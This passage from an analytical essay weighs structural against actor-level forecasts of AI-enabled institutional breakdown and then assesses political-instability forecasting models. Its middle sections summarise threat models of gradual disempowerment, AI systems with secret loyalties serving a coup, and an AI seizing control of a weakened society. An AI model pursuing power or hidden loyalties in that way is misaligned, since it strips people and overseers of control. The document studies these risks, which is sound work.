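The loop doubles the original harm when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the total harm grows without limit. Bales likewise warns that loops are most worrying when each cycle is almost as strong as the one before.

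But *r* could also be negative. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, as Bales acknowledges, and AI might help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. If each unit of harm prompted reforms that prevented half a unit, *r* would be −0.5 and the total would fall to two thirds of the original harm. Bales sets these possibilities aside because the aim is only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. Forecasters might therefore use the argument to choose what to measure, such as spare staff and public trust, but they can't use it to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

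### Losing control while the work gets done

Humans could also lose control of institutions without any obvious crisis. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the main systems of society. They argue that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a single transformative advance or a hostile AI system.

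Bales describes how competition might produce this result. AI systems come to do many tasks better than people, or more cheaply, so companies and governments delegate more to them. Groups that refuse become less competitive. Eventually AI systems make most of the important decisions, and any group that takes back control on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. The systems may also pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, at the expense of things people care about more, such as wellbeing.

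This makes ordinary performance figures a poor warning of breakdown. A benefits agency might pay claims faster and more cheaply every year while its staff lost the ability to explain or change its decisions. A gradual breakdown like this may also look sudden when it ends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that wear down resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A researcher who recorded only that event would date the breakdown years too late and probably misidentify its cause.

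*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that these scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Yet AI developers need electricity, investment, chips and working courts. If institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might slow too, which would give people time to recover some control. The assumption is more plausible if welfare offices and newspapers decay first while the power grid and chip factories keep working.

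Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that everyday use of AI causes institutions to decay. The two Boston University law professors use "institution" for the shared norms of a field, such as law or journalism, and "organisation" for a particular court or newspaper. They think an institution survives because its members can adapt its rules and the public accepts it as legitimate. When staff hand skilled work to AI, they lose practice and pass on less knowledge to their successors, so fewer people can catch the AI's mistakes. When an AI system decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, patients may never learn why a claim was refused, and so can't contest the rule behind the decision. People who use flattering AI systems also get less practice at handling disagreement with colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions to become rigid and lose public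 trust as a result, even when the AI works as designed.

Hartzog and Silbey's evidence is much weaker than their conclusion that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". They cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. In another survey, 42% of people who had received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy. These findings are about individual workers and fall far short of showing that a profession will collapse. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI rarely generates truly original ideas, which is hard to reconcile with Todd's report that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. But this error doesn't necessarily make institutions safer, because better AI gives managers more reason to hand over the work that would have trained the next generation of staff.

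The law professor Andrew Perlman raises a different objection in a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, and neglect cases where AI might repair existing faults. MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud program, shows how much the baseline matters. The program did worse than the staff, but reviewers reversed almost half of the staff-assisted findings they checked, so returning to the staff process wouldn't have given Michigan a sound system. A useful structural indicator would compare an agency with its own record before it adopted AI.

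### Overwhelming a sound institution

All these arguments depend on an institution's condition affecting whether it survives, but a capable enough attacker might make its condition irrelevant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The authors reason that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to do all these jobs would remove that check.

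They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. The chief executive of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later deploys. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. The researchers estimate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. They were writing in April 2025 about AI far more advanced than the systems of that time. AI has improved quickly at hacking since then, but replacing an army would take much more than breaking into a test network.

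This argument for the danger of powerful actors also relies on structural conditions. Loyal AI soldiers are a threat only once an army has deployed them, and secret loyalties work only if auditors fail to find them. Exclusive access is possible because few organisations build the most advanced AI, and Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier. Many of their remedies are also institutional, such as having governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The hardest case for the structural view is a company whose AI secretly designs and builds weapons without human workers who might expose the plan. Good courts and a professional army might not help much against that, but inspectors inside the company could.

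A simple model can show when an institution's strength stops mattering. Let *c* be the attacker's capability and *d* the strength of the institution's defence, both in invented units, and suppose an attack succeeds with probability *c* / (*c* + *d*).

| Attacker's capability | Success against a weak institution (d = 1) | Success against a strong institution (d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
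| 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

The weak institution is five times as likely as the strong one to fall to the least capable attacker, but the two are in almost equal danger from the most capable one, as the actor-centred view predicts. An attacker needs a capability of 1 for an even chance against the weak institution and 9 against the strong one. If capability doubles every year, the strong institution's greater strength delays that point by about 3.2 years, because 2 to the power of 3.2 is roughly 9.

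Bales similarly concludes that an AI system would need less capability to seize control of a society that has already given AI systems much of its power and lost much of its ability to respond. The system would also risk less by trying, so even one with a fairly weak drive for power might try. Even people who expect takeover to be the main danger therefore have a reason to track the health of institutions.

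Institutions need to be able to recover from harm as well as resist it. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time are unlikely to contain every danger. Mengesha blames the neglect on incentives, since a company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits. But Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risk. Recovery plans, such as paying benefits by hand, can help an agency through a temporary disruption but are no use after a catastrophe that nobody survives.

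### Where and when

Institutions may also determine how quickly AI capabilities take effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They nevertheless think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of capability progress will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to run them. Kapoor and colleagues accuse many AI company leaders of "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and see the same belief in critics who focus mainly on slowing capabilities.

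This argument is more persuasive about gradual breakdown than about attacks. An agency can't lose control of its decisions to software it hasn't installed, so adoption figures should predict when gradual breakdown will occur better than model scores do. But a criminal group can use a new model the day it is released. If the agency it attacks needs three years to approve a new system, the delay slows the agency's defences but not the attackers. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore protect an institution from its own mistakes with AI while making it more vulnerable to attack.

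Whether capability or vulnerability is the better indicator also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. In a hypothetical example, attackers can use the same publicly available model against two agencies, are equally interested in both, and would do equal damage to either. Threat is the chance of a serious attack in a year, and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. Over the year, the model's capability doubles, which is assumed to double the threat, and each agency's vulnerability rises by 5%.

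| | Threat | Vulnerability | Risk of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, this year | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| Agency B, this year | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| Agency A, next year | 0.20 | 0.21 | 4.2% |
| Agency B, next year | 0.20 | 0.63 | 12.6% |

In either year, B faces three times A's risk. Capability is the same for both, so the difference comes from vulnerability. Over time, each agency's risk rises by a factor of 2.1, with capability contributing a factor of 2 and vulnerability a factor of 1.05. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, capability accounts for 93% of the increase. Forecasters should therefore look first at vulnerability to judge where a breakdown is most likely, and at capability to judge when the danger will rise.

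Whether AI capability or institutional weakness appears to matter more can depend on the choice of data. A researcher who compared fifty agencies in a single year would find that the capability of public models predicted nothing, because it would be identical for all fifty. A researcher who followed one agency for five years might find the same of vulnerability, because it would barely have changed. Either finding could be correct for the data studied but wrong if applied to the other comparison.

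The rule has exceptions. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, but if developers restrict the best ones, attackers in some places will have better tools than attackers elsewhere, and capability will also help predict where attacks happen. So will intent, because a ransomware gang may prefer a payments contractor to a library. Vulnerability can also determine timing when it changes suddenly. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, for example, began when the law changed but the software stayed the same. A list of new laws that required software changes might have helped predict that date, while a chart of AI progress would not have.

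### When the factors cause one another

The two-agency comparison lets capability and vulnerability change separately, but several of the arguments for structural explanation imply that they don't. Hartzog and Silbey changed their minds about this, in a passage Marcus quotes in *How Generative AI is destroying society*. They began with the idea that AI mainly worsened existing problems in already vulnerable institutions. While writing the paper, they came to think that the design of AI systems was itself weakening institutions. Their first view fits the formula that multiplies threat by vulnerability. Under their second view, AI adoption increases vulnerability, so a forecaster can't project one factor while holding the other constant.

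The size of the error depends on how closely the factors are linked. Suppose that threat is proportional to capability, and vulnerability is proportional to capability raised to the power *e*. Doubling capability then multiplies risk by 2^(1+e), until vulnerability nears its maximum of 1. If *e* is zero, the factors are independent and risk doubles. If *e* is 0.5, perhaps because managers cut human reviewers as the software improves, risk rises 2.8 times. If *e* is −0.5, perhaps because the agency uses the same models to find and fix its own weaknesses, risk rises only 1.4 times. If *e* is −1, better defence cancels the increase in threat and risk stays the same.

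Links of this kind can also change how institutions rank. Suppose Agency A, the safer of the two, replaces most of its reviewers with AI during the year, and its vulnerability rises from 0.20 to 0.70. With a threat of 0.20, its risk next year is 14%, which is higher than B's 12.6%. A forecaster who relied on this year's vulnerability scores would have picked the wrong agency as the riskier one. Multiplying the factors still works if the forecaster measures both again next year. But a forecast made today also needs to account for how fast each agency is adopting AI and whether anyone will still be checking the results.

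It would also be hard to divide the blame for A's extra 12 percentage points of risk. The higher threat alone would have added 2 points, and the higher vulnerability alone 5. The other 5 arise only because both increased, and the vulnerability itself increased because the agency adopted AI. A forecaster can get the total right without dividing the blame, but needs a realistic value for *e*, which can only come from records of how real agencies changed as they adopted AI.

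## How well did structural models forecast political instability?

There are too few known cases of AI-enabled breakdown to test whether structural indicators can predict it. But political scientists have about three decades of results from using such indicators to forecast instability in whole countries. In 1994, at the request of US Vice President Al Gore, a group of academics called the State Failure Task Force began working as consultants to the Central Intelligence Agency to forecast when governments would collapse. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) was the first independent scholarly evaluation of the group's work. The group, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, produced a model that uses four facts about a country to forecast a crisis two years ahead. The model did very well in its first test but much worse over the following decade.

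### How the Task Force built its model

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, counted three kinds of event as instability. The first was civil war, a conflict with state forces that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. The second was "adverse regime change", such as the collapse of central authority or a sharp move from democracy towards dictatorship. They identified most of these changes by a fall of at least six points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. The third was genocide or politicide, in which a state tries to destroy a communal or political group. Peaceful transitions to democracy did not count. The researchers treated events in one country as a single episode if they overlapped or came less than five years apart.

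They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year), a base rate of 1.9%. They had reliable data from two years before onset for 117 of the episodes.

Because there were so few onsets, the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare illnesses. They matched each onset with three stable cases, chosen at random from the same region and year. Without this matching, a model might reflect little more than regional differences, such as Africa having had more crises than Europe. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, for example, they picked three others in the region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data from 1967.

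They then used conditional logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each condition distinguishes the unstable country from its three matches. Each country gets a score

s = e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a condition, such as the infant mortality rate, and each b is its weight. Given that one of countries A, B, C and D became unstable, the probability that it was A is

s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D)

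The software chooses the weights that make the actual onsets as probable as possible. Anything the four countries share, such as their region or the end of the Cold War, multiplies all four scores equally and cancels out.

The final model had four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four bordering states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type had five categories. One was "partial democracy with factionalism", in which a country holds competitive elections but polarised blocs fight each other without compromise.

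| Condition | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16.0 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10.2 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
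| Conflict in four or more bordering states | Fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

Suppose exactly one of four countries became unstable. If country A were a factional partial democracy and the other three were full autocracies, with everything else equal, the model would give A a 92% chance (36.9 / 39.9) of being the one that became unstable.

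To turn scores into yes-or-no forecasts, the researchers chose a cut-off at which the model made errors at about the same rate for onsets and for stable cases. In the sample they reported, it correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "over 80% accuracy". The model was almost as accurate (75%) with data from four years before the onset, so the conditions it measured seem to be lasting.

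The model was also simpler than the researchers had expected. They had thought they would need a different model for each kind of crisis, with many variables interacting, but neural networks did no better than the model's four predictors. A partial list of the variables they tried and rejected has 38 entries, including income per head, inequality, ethnic diversity and inflation. It also includes openness to trade, which had been one of three predictors in the Task Force's 1995 model. Either the causes of instability had changed or the choice of predictors depended heavily on the sample.

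### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model out of sample by simulating the forecasts of an analyst who had the model in 1994. They fitted the weights to data up to that year, ranked the world's eligible countries by risk, and checked which became unstable in 1995. They then added the new data, refitted the weights and ranked countries for 1996, repeating this each year through 2004. For this test they used ordinary logistic regression with a term for each region, because the matched version can't compare countries in different regions. They counted a ranking in the top fifth as a warning.

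| | Became unstable | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The top fifth of country-years by predicted risk contained 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, a recall of 85.7%, and 14 of these were in the top tenth. Instability followed 7.2% of country-years in the top fifth and 0.3% of the rest, so the ranking separated higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones well.

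But the test was only partly out-of-sample. Although the imaginary analyst fitted the weights using only past data, the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model put three of the other four in the top fifth. That is a good result, but four cases are far too few to validate a model.

### The price of a warning

Of the 251 warnings, 233 were false alarms. Precision was 18/251, or 7.2%, which is about one correct warning in 14. Applying the top-fifth rule to all of the world's 190 or so countries, including tiny states and those already in crisis, would have produced 380 warnings in ten years. With the same 18 successes, 362 of those would have been false alarms and precision would have been only 4.7%.

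A model can be more than 80% accurate and still have such low precision because onsets are rare. In 10,000 country-years with a base rate of 1.9%, there are 190 onsets and 9,810 stable cases. A model that correctly classifies 80% of each group catches 152 onsets and raises 1,962 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 152/2,114, or 7.2%, which matches the real test. In the matched sample, the same model flagged about 94 onsets and 64 stable cases, for a precision of 59%. Its precision was higher only because the researchers had made one case in four an onset.

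More accurate models would still raise many false alarms, because instability is rare. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, considers a world of 150 countries with five new civil wars a year. A model with 80% accuracy would flag 33 countries, four of which would have civil wars. Ulfelder, who co-developed the Task Force model, did not expect to see 95% accuracy in his lifetime, and even a model that accurate would flag 12 countries to identify five wars. At the Task Force's base rate, a model with equal false-positive and false-negative rates would need to be 98.1% accurate for half its warnings to be correct.

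Some of the false alarms were early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. At the average rate, only about 9% would do so in five years and 17% in ten. If the model flags a country for five years running and war comes in the fifth, the scoring counts one success and four false alarms. Such early warnings might be good enough for a government deciding where to build up its expertise, but not for one deciding when to evacuate its citizens.

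The value of the warnings depends on what people do with them. If the warnings have 7.2% precision and prevention works in a quarter of the countries that would otherwise collapse, users must act on about 56 warnings to avert one crisis. This is worthwhile if the burden of acting on each warning is less than one fifty-sixth of the harm the crisis would do. Ulfelder thinks genocide easily meets this condition, and argues that expert judgement, the usual alternative, is likely to be even less accurate.

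### The next decade

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model again on 2005–2014. The countries it ranked in the top fifth for risk accounted for 35.3% of instability onsets, down from 85.7% in the earlier test. A random ranking would have captured 20%.

The 35.3% figure represents six onsets out of 17. If the top fifth again held about 250 country-years, users would have received some 40 warnings for each onset the model caught. A random ranking would catch six or more of 17 onsets about 11% of the time, so it is not certain that the model still beat chance. However, bad luck is a poor explanation for the decline itself. If underlying recall had been the same in both decades, a drop this large would occur only about once in 500 tries, though this slightly overstates the evidence for a real decline because the comparison starts from the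 model's best decade.

Bowlsby and colleagues also calculated the model's AUROC for successive ten-year windows, each starting a year after the last. Performance varied substantially and peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. A model of stable causes should perform about equally well in every window. A single test, however careful, can't reveal this kind of variation.

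Removing the Arab uprisings that began around 2011 from the data did not restore the model's performance, although they had seemed a likely cause of its decline. They struck autocracies, which the model rates as the safest type of regime, so it was bound to rank many of those countries too low. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similarly unstable performance in two models besides the Task Force's, a 2017 model of nonviolent uprisings by Jay Ulfelder and Erica Chenoweth, who co-wrote the re-test, and a 2013 model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues.

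### What can break

A structural break can damage a forecasting model in several ways, and not all of them are equally serious. A logistic model has the form

log odds of onset = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

If only *a* changes, the odds rise or fall by the same factor everywhere. For example, odds of 10 to 100 in one country and 1 to 100 in another might fall to 5 to 100 and 0.5 to 100. The forecaster's published probabilities would then be about twice as high as they should be, but the order of the countries, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. If the weights (the *b*s) change, the order changes too, and the forecaster will be watching the wrong countries. A new cause that is not in the equation, such as social media, may also appear.

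Recall, the share of onsets that occurred in the top-ranked fifth of countries, depends only on the order of the countries, so a worldwide decline in instability can't explain why it fell to 35.3%. The problem must have been in the weights or the list of predictors, and there are several explanations for it.

One possible explanation is that the causes of instability changed. When Bowlsby and colleagues fitted the model to 2005–2014, none of its core predictors was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for each apparent effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only 17 onsets instead of 117, the uncertainty around each weight would be roughly 2.6 times as large. Even if the causes had not changed, infant mortality, neighbouring conflicts and discrimination would probably all have lost their significance. Factionalism would probably have stayed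 significant because its original effect was so large, so its loss of significance is more informative than that of the other predictors.

Another explanation is misspecification, meaning that the model had the wrong variables or combined them wrongly from the start. Factionalism might have been a proxy for something else, such as the fragility of states that had only recently begun to hold elections. It would then predict instability only as long as the two occurred together. In the data this would look just like a change in causes, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Forecasters would need to keep refitting the model if the causes keep changing, but if a better variable exists, they would need to find it.

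Measurement error could also lower a model's score, and the discrimination measure is the most likely source here. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the measure had not been updated since 2009. Because the model uses data from two years earlier, forecasts for 2012 to 2014 would have needed values that did not exist. But discrimination was the weakest of the four predictors, so outdated values are unlikely to have caused most of the decline.

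The last explanation is that the researchers unintentionally fitted the model to quirks of their data. They tried dozens of variables and kept the combination that best classified onsets up to 2003. Some of the model's success would have come from coincidences in those cases and would not have carried over to later ones. This explains the drop after 2004 well, but it explains less well why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, since most of the onsets used to choose the predictors came from before 1995. Changing causes, or a proxy that worked unusually well after the Cold War, would more easily explain that peak.

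There are too few onsets per decade to tell how much each explanation contributed. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change, and that researchers should be careful about treating good predictions as proof of a theory. Goldstone and colleagues came close to doing this when they concluded from their model's accuracy that political institutions matter more than economic conditions.

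### A predictor that partly contains the outcome

There was already reason to doubt the model's strongest predictor. Studies had found more civil war in countries halfway between democracy and dictatorship, but they used the Polity scale, which partly measures political violence. Its coding guidelines describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mention civil war as an extreme form of it. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) removed the components that included this category, and the relationship disappeared.

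Goldstone and colleagues answered by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If factionalism predicted instability only because it recorded unrest, its effect should have shrunk once they controlled for unrest separately, but it hardly changed. This reply is good but not conclusive, because counts of riots and protests are rough, and an expert who codes a country as factional may have noticed hostility that the counts miss.

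A second overlap is that most adverse regime changes are large falls on the Polity scale, and the regime categories come from components of the same scale. A country near the bottom can't fall another six points, so the definition makes full autocracies less likely to be counted as having an adverse regime change. This may help explain why the odds of such a change were 157 times as high for factional partial democracies as for full autocracies (95% interval 21 to 1,164).

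These problems don't necessarily make the forecasts useless to someone who only wants a warning. Low-level violence that comes two years before a war is still useful to know about. Baillie and colleagues note that the forecasts remain fair if experts finalize the regime codes before the prediction is made. But an expert who codes 1993 knowing that war broke out in 1995 may see more factionalism than was visible at the time.

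If the factionalism measure partly records threats and intimidation, then the best predictor in the best-known structural model was partly an actor-level signal. The model's early success would then be weaker evidence of how well lasting conditions alone can predict a breakdown.

### Tests on later data

No published re-test of the four-predictor model appears to go beyond 2014, and one would be difficult without new data on state-led discrimination, one of the predictors. Baillie and colleagues instead built a successor with three predictors: regime type, infant mortality and years since the last crisis. They chose these using data from 1975 to 1999 and tested the model on forecasts made from 2000 to 2015.

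The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a user lowers the cut-off to catch more onsets. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which is 2% here. The one-year model scored 0.108 in the early period and 0.078 in the later one. The later score was still about four times better than chance, but it meant an average precision of only around 8%.

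Baillie and colleagues find it reassuring that 0.078 lies within the 95% interval they had calculated from the earlier period. But that interval ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so a model that had lost more than half its performance would also have fallen within it. The model also tended to predict too many crises among the riskiest countries. They suggest this may reflect a long decline in instability, which would be the milder kind of break, where the probabilities are wrong but the ranking of countries may still be right.

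Extra complexity did not improve the forecasts. A standard statistical method that selected predictors automatically from the same list scored only 0.038 on the one-year test. It picked 11 predictors on average, and a different set each time. Adding older data stopped improving performance once the model had about 17 years of it to learn from.

The conflict model that Hegre and colleagues published in 2013 has a better record. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reported an AUROC of 0.937 for 2007–2009. A warning threshold of 30% probability would have identified 79% of conflicts, with false alarms in 8.5% of peaceful cases. The team also published forecasts for later years before the events, which makes them a stricter test than most. Three of its members checked the forecasts for 2010–2018 in *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021). The same threshold identified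 nearly 70% of wars, with false alarms in 3.5% of peaceful cases. The model predicted conflict in Burkina Faso but missed the wars in Libya and Syria, and it was much better at predicting where wars would happen than when. The accompanying journal article, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), adds that the model failed to predict some broad regional shifts.

These figures look much better than the Task Force's, but the task was easier because it included continuing wars as well as onsets. Including continuing wars also raises the base rate. If 15% of country-years were at war, a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would give a precision of 78%. With a base rate of 1.9%, the same rates would give a precision of 28%. Recall would probably also be lower for new wars alone. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil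 Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, report that onsets remain much harder to forecast than continuing conflict. They also warn that short test periods can make a model look better than it is, because one that always predicts peace scores well if no war starts during the test.

People still apply the Task Force model. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes the Polity data, used it to judge that a change to "factional competition" had put the United States at high risk of instability. But Baillie and colleagues point out that their data contain no rich factional democracies. A model can still calculate a risk for such a country by combining patterns from poor factional democracies with patterns from rich countries of other kinds, but the data provide no evidence that this works.

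People would probably also disagree about whether the American warning was right. The Center's own list of coups includes an attempted coup on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025, the day of a presidential inauguration. Whether the warning counts as a success may depend on whether one accepts both entries or regards the second as an ordinary transfer of power. In a decade with 17 onsets, a few disputed cases like this can change recall by ten percentage points or more.

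### Lessons for forecasting AI-enabled breakdown

The Task Force needed 49 years of history to collect 117 usable onsets, and those supported only four predictors. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no past cases to fit a structural model to, so the model's weights would have to come from theory, expert opinion or analogies with other disasters, and nobody could check them against actual AI catastrophes.

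Genocides are too rare to model well, so Ulfelder suggests that forecasters predict a broader class of mass killings, or smaller atrocities in places where none were already happening. Forecasters of AI-enabled breakdown could partly avoid the same problem by predicting modest breakdowns in individual agencies, such as a court finding that software had unlawfully stopped thousands of payments. If 2,000 agencies used automated decisions and 2% a year suffered such a failure, there would be 40 cases a year. In about three years, researchers could collect as many onsets as the Task Force had, provided that someone recorded the failures consistently.

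A model that predicts small failures might not predict large ones, though. The Task Force's four predictors together worked for both civil wars and regime changes, but one of them, discrimination, roughly tripled the odds of civil war and had no clear effect on regime change. An indicator that predicts unlawful benefit cuts might likewise be unrelated to whether an agency survives a cyberattack.

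Structural breaks are also likely to come faster with AI. Baillie and colleagues could use 17 years of political history because infant mortality and elections meant much the same throughout. No welfare office used a large language model 17 years ago, and data from even three years ago describe agencies that used much weaker systems and faced much weaker attackers.

How much this matters depends on which part of the equation changes. If better AI makes every agency easier to attack, published probabilities will soon be too low, but the ranking of agencies by vulnerability could stay useful. If AI changes what makes an agency vulnerable, the ranking will fail as well. For example, a large, experienced staff might protect an agency when its main danger is faulty software, but might give attackers more people to deceive once AI can imitate a colleague's voice. The weight on staff size would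 then change sign, and agencies at the bottom of the risk list would move towards the top.

Vreeland's objection would also apply to a measure of agency oversight based partly on the number of past scandals. If poor oversight, measured this way, predicted scandals, researchers would have shown that agencies with past failures tend to fail again. That may be useful, but it would not show that better oversight would prevent the next failure. Researchers should therefore record past failures as a separate variable.

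Precision will stay low whichever indicators are used. If 2% of 2,000 agencies fail, a model with 80% accuracy would flag 424 agencies, including 32 of the 40 that fail. A regulator could reasonably ask all 424 to practise paying claims by hand for a day, but it could not justify making them all replace their software.

Forecasters can't prevent a structural break, but they can notice one sooner than political scientists did if they publish their indicators and rankings in advance, leave them unchanged, and score them as failures occur. If a model's true recall were still 86%, it would catch two or fewer of the next five onsets only about 2% of the time, so a result that poor would be good reason to stop trusting the model. Five onsets take about two and a half years at the Task Force's rate of about two a year, but five agency failures would take only about six weeks if there were 40 a year.

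## Do recent events forecast breakdown better than structure does?

Structural models have been better at showing where a crisis might start than when, partly because forecasters can't use a condition that barely changes to predict which month a crisis will begin. *The right kind of variance*, a post on the conflict-forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, compares Denmark with Mauritania. Mauritania had a GDP of about $2,000 per person and a president who took power in a coup, so its risk of civil war was clearly higher than Denmark's. But these facts barely changed from month to month, so a model that relies on them will give Mauritania almost the same risk every month.

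Forecasters can check this for any predictor by splitting its variation into two parts:

Σ(x_ct − x̄)² = Σ(x̄_c − x̄)² + Σ(x_ct − x̄_c)²

Here x_ct is the value for country c at time t, x̄_c is that country's average, and x̄ is the average for all countries. The first term on the right is variation between countries, which helps predict where breakdown will happen. The second is variation within countries over time, which helps predict when. The standard deviation of average GDP per person across countries was $15,400. Within a country, GDP usually grew by about 2% a year, give or take 6 points, which is less than $900 for a country at the global average. The share of a country that is mountainous, a predictor in some early civil war models, doesn't change. Counts of protests and clashes vary about as much within countries as between them. This makes them better candidates for predicting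 timing, but variation alone doesn't make them predictive, since random noise varies too.

A model can have a high AUROC without predicting when wars will start. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries are fragile, and wars start only in those 10. A model gives the fragile countries the same high score every month and the others the same low one. A month in which a war starts will outrank the 90% of peaceful months that belong to stable countries and tie with the rest. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.95. But within any one fragile country, every month gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

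### Why near-identical societies can have opposite outcomes

Better structural data might not solve the problem. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

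If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a researcher comparing the two crowds would find them almost identical.

If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, the crowd grows from n to F(n) at each step and stops growing when the two are equal. The jump can also happen in crowds with less regular thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but everyone joins if it is 13.

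A large survey could probably tell a spread of 12 from a spread of 13 if people answered honestly. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the East European revolutions of 1989, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people often don't. Those who dislike a government may pretend to support it because open opposition is dangerous. Each weighs the discomfort of pretending against the danger of speaking out, and the danger falls as more people speak out. In Granovetter's second crowd, the person whose threshold is 2 might become slightly angrier, lowering that threshold to 1. That person looks just as loyal as before, but the next protest will bring out everyone. A society can therefore come close to revolution without anyone knowing.

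Small differences affect the outcome only near a tipping point. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, practically nobody would riot, and changing one person's threshold would make no difference. Structural data may therefore help forecasters rule out a crisis in Denmark even if they can't predict when one will happen in Mauritania. Recent events can reveal some of the hidden thresholds. An analyst who has watched ten people join knows that those ten were willing, but not whether an eleventh is. The model also applies only to crises in which people respond to one another, such as uprisings and bank runs. It doesn't cover failures like the one in Australia, where outdated software cancelled thousands of benefit payments.

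In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) tested how well structure predicts nonviolent uprisings, which are the kind of crisis the theory describes. They compared four families of explanation: grievances, modernisation, people's resources for organising, and political opportunity, meaning features of the political system that make a challenge easier. Political opportunity did best, including on data held back from the models. They then combined the strongest predictors from all four and forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012. Every model had mixed results in this test, which they took as a reason to emphasise people's choices more and structure less.

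That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The test covered only two years, one of them the year of the Arab uprisings, and a missing structural variable could have produced the same errors that unpredictable choices would. A stronger test would compare how well breakdown is predicted by a model of what people have recently done and by a model of the conditions they live in.

### A contest between events and structure

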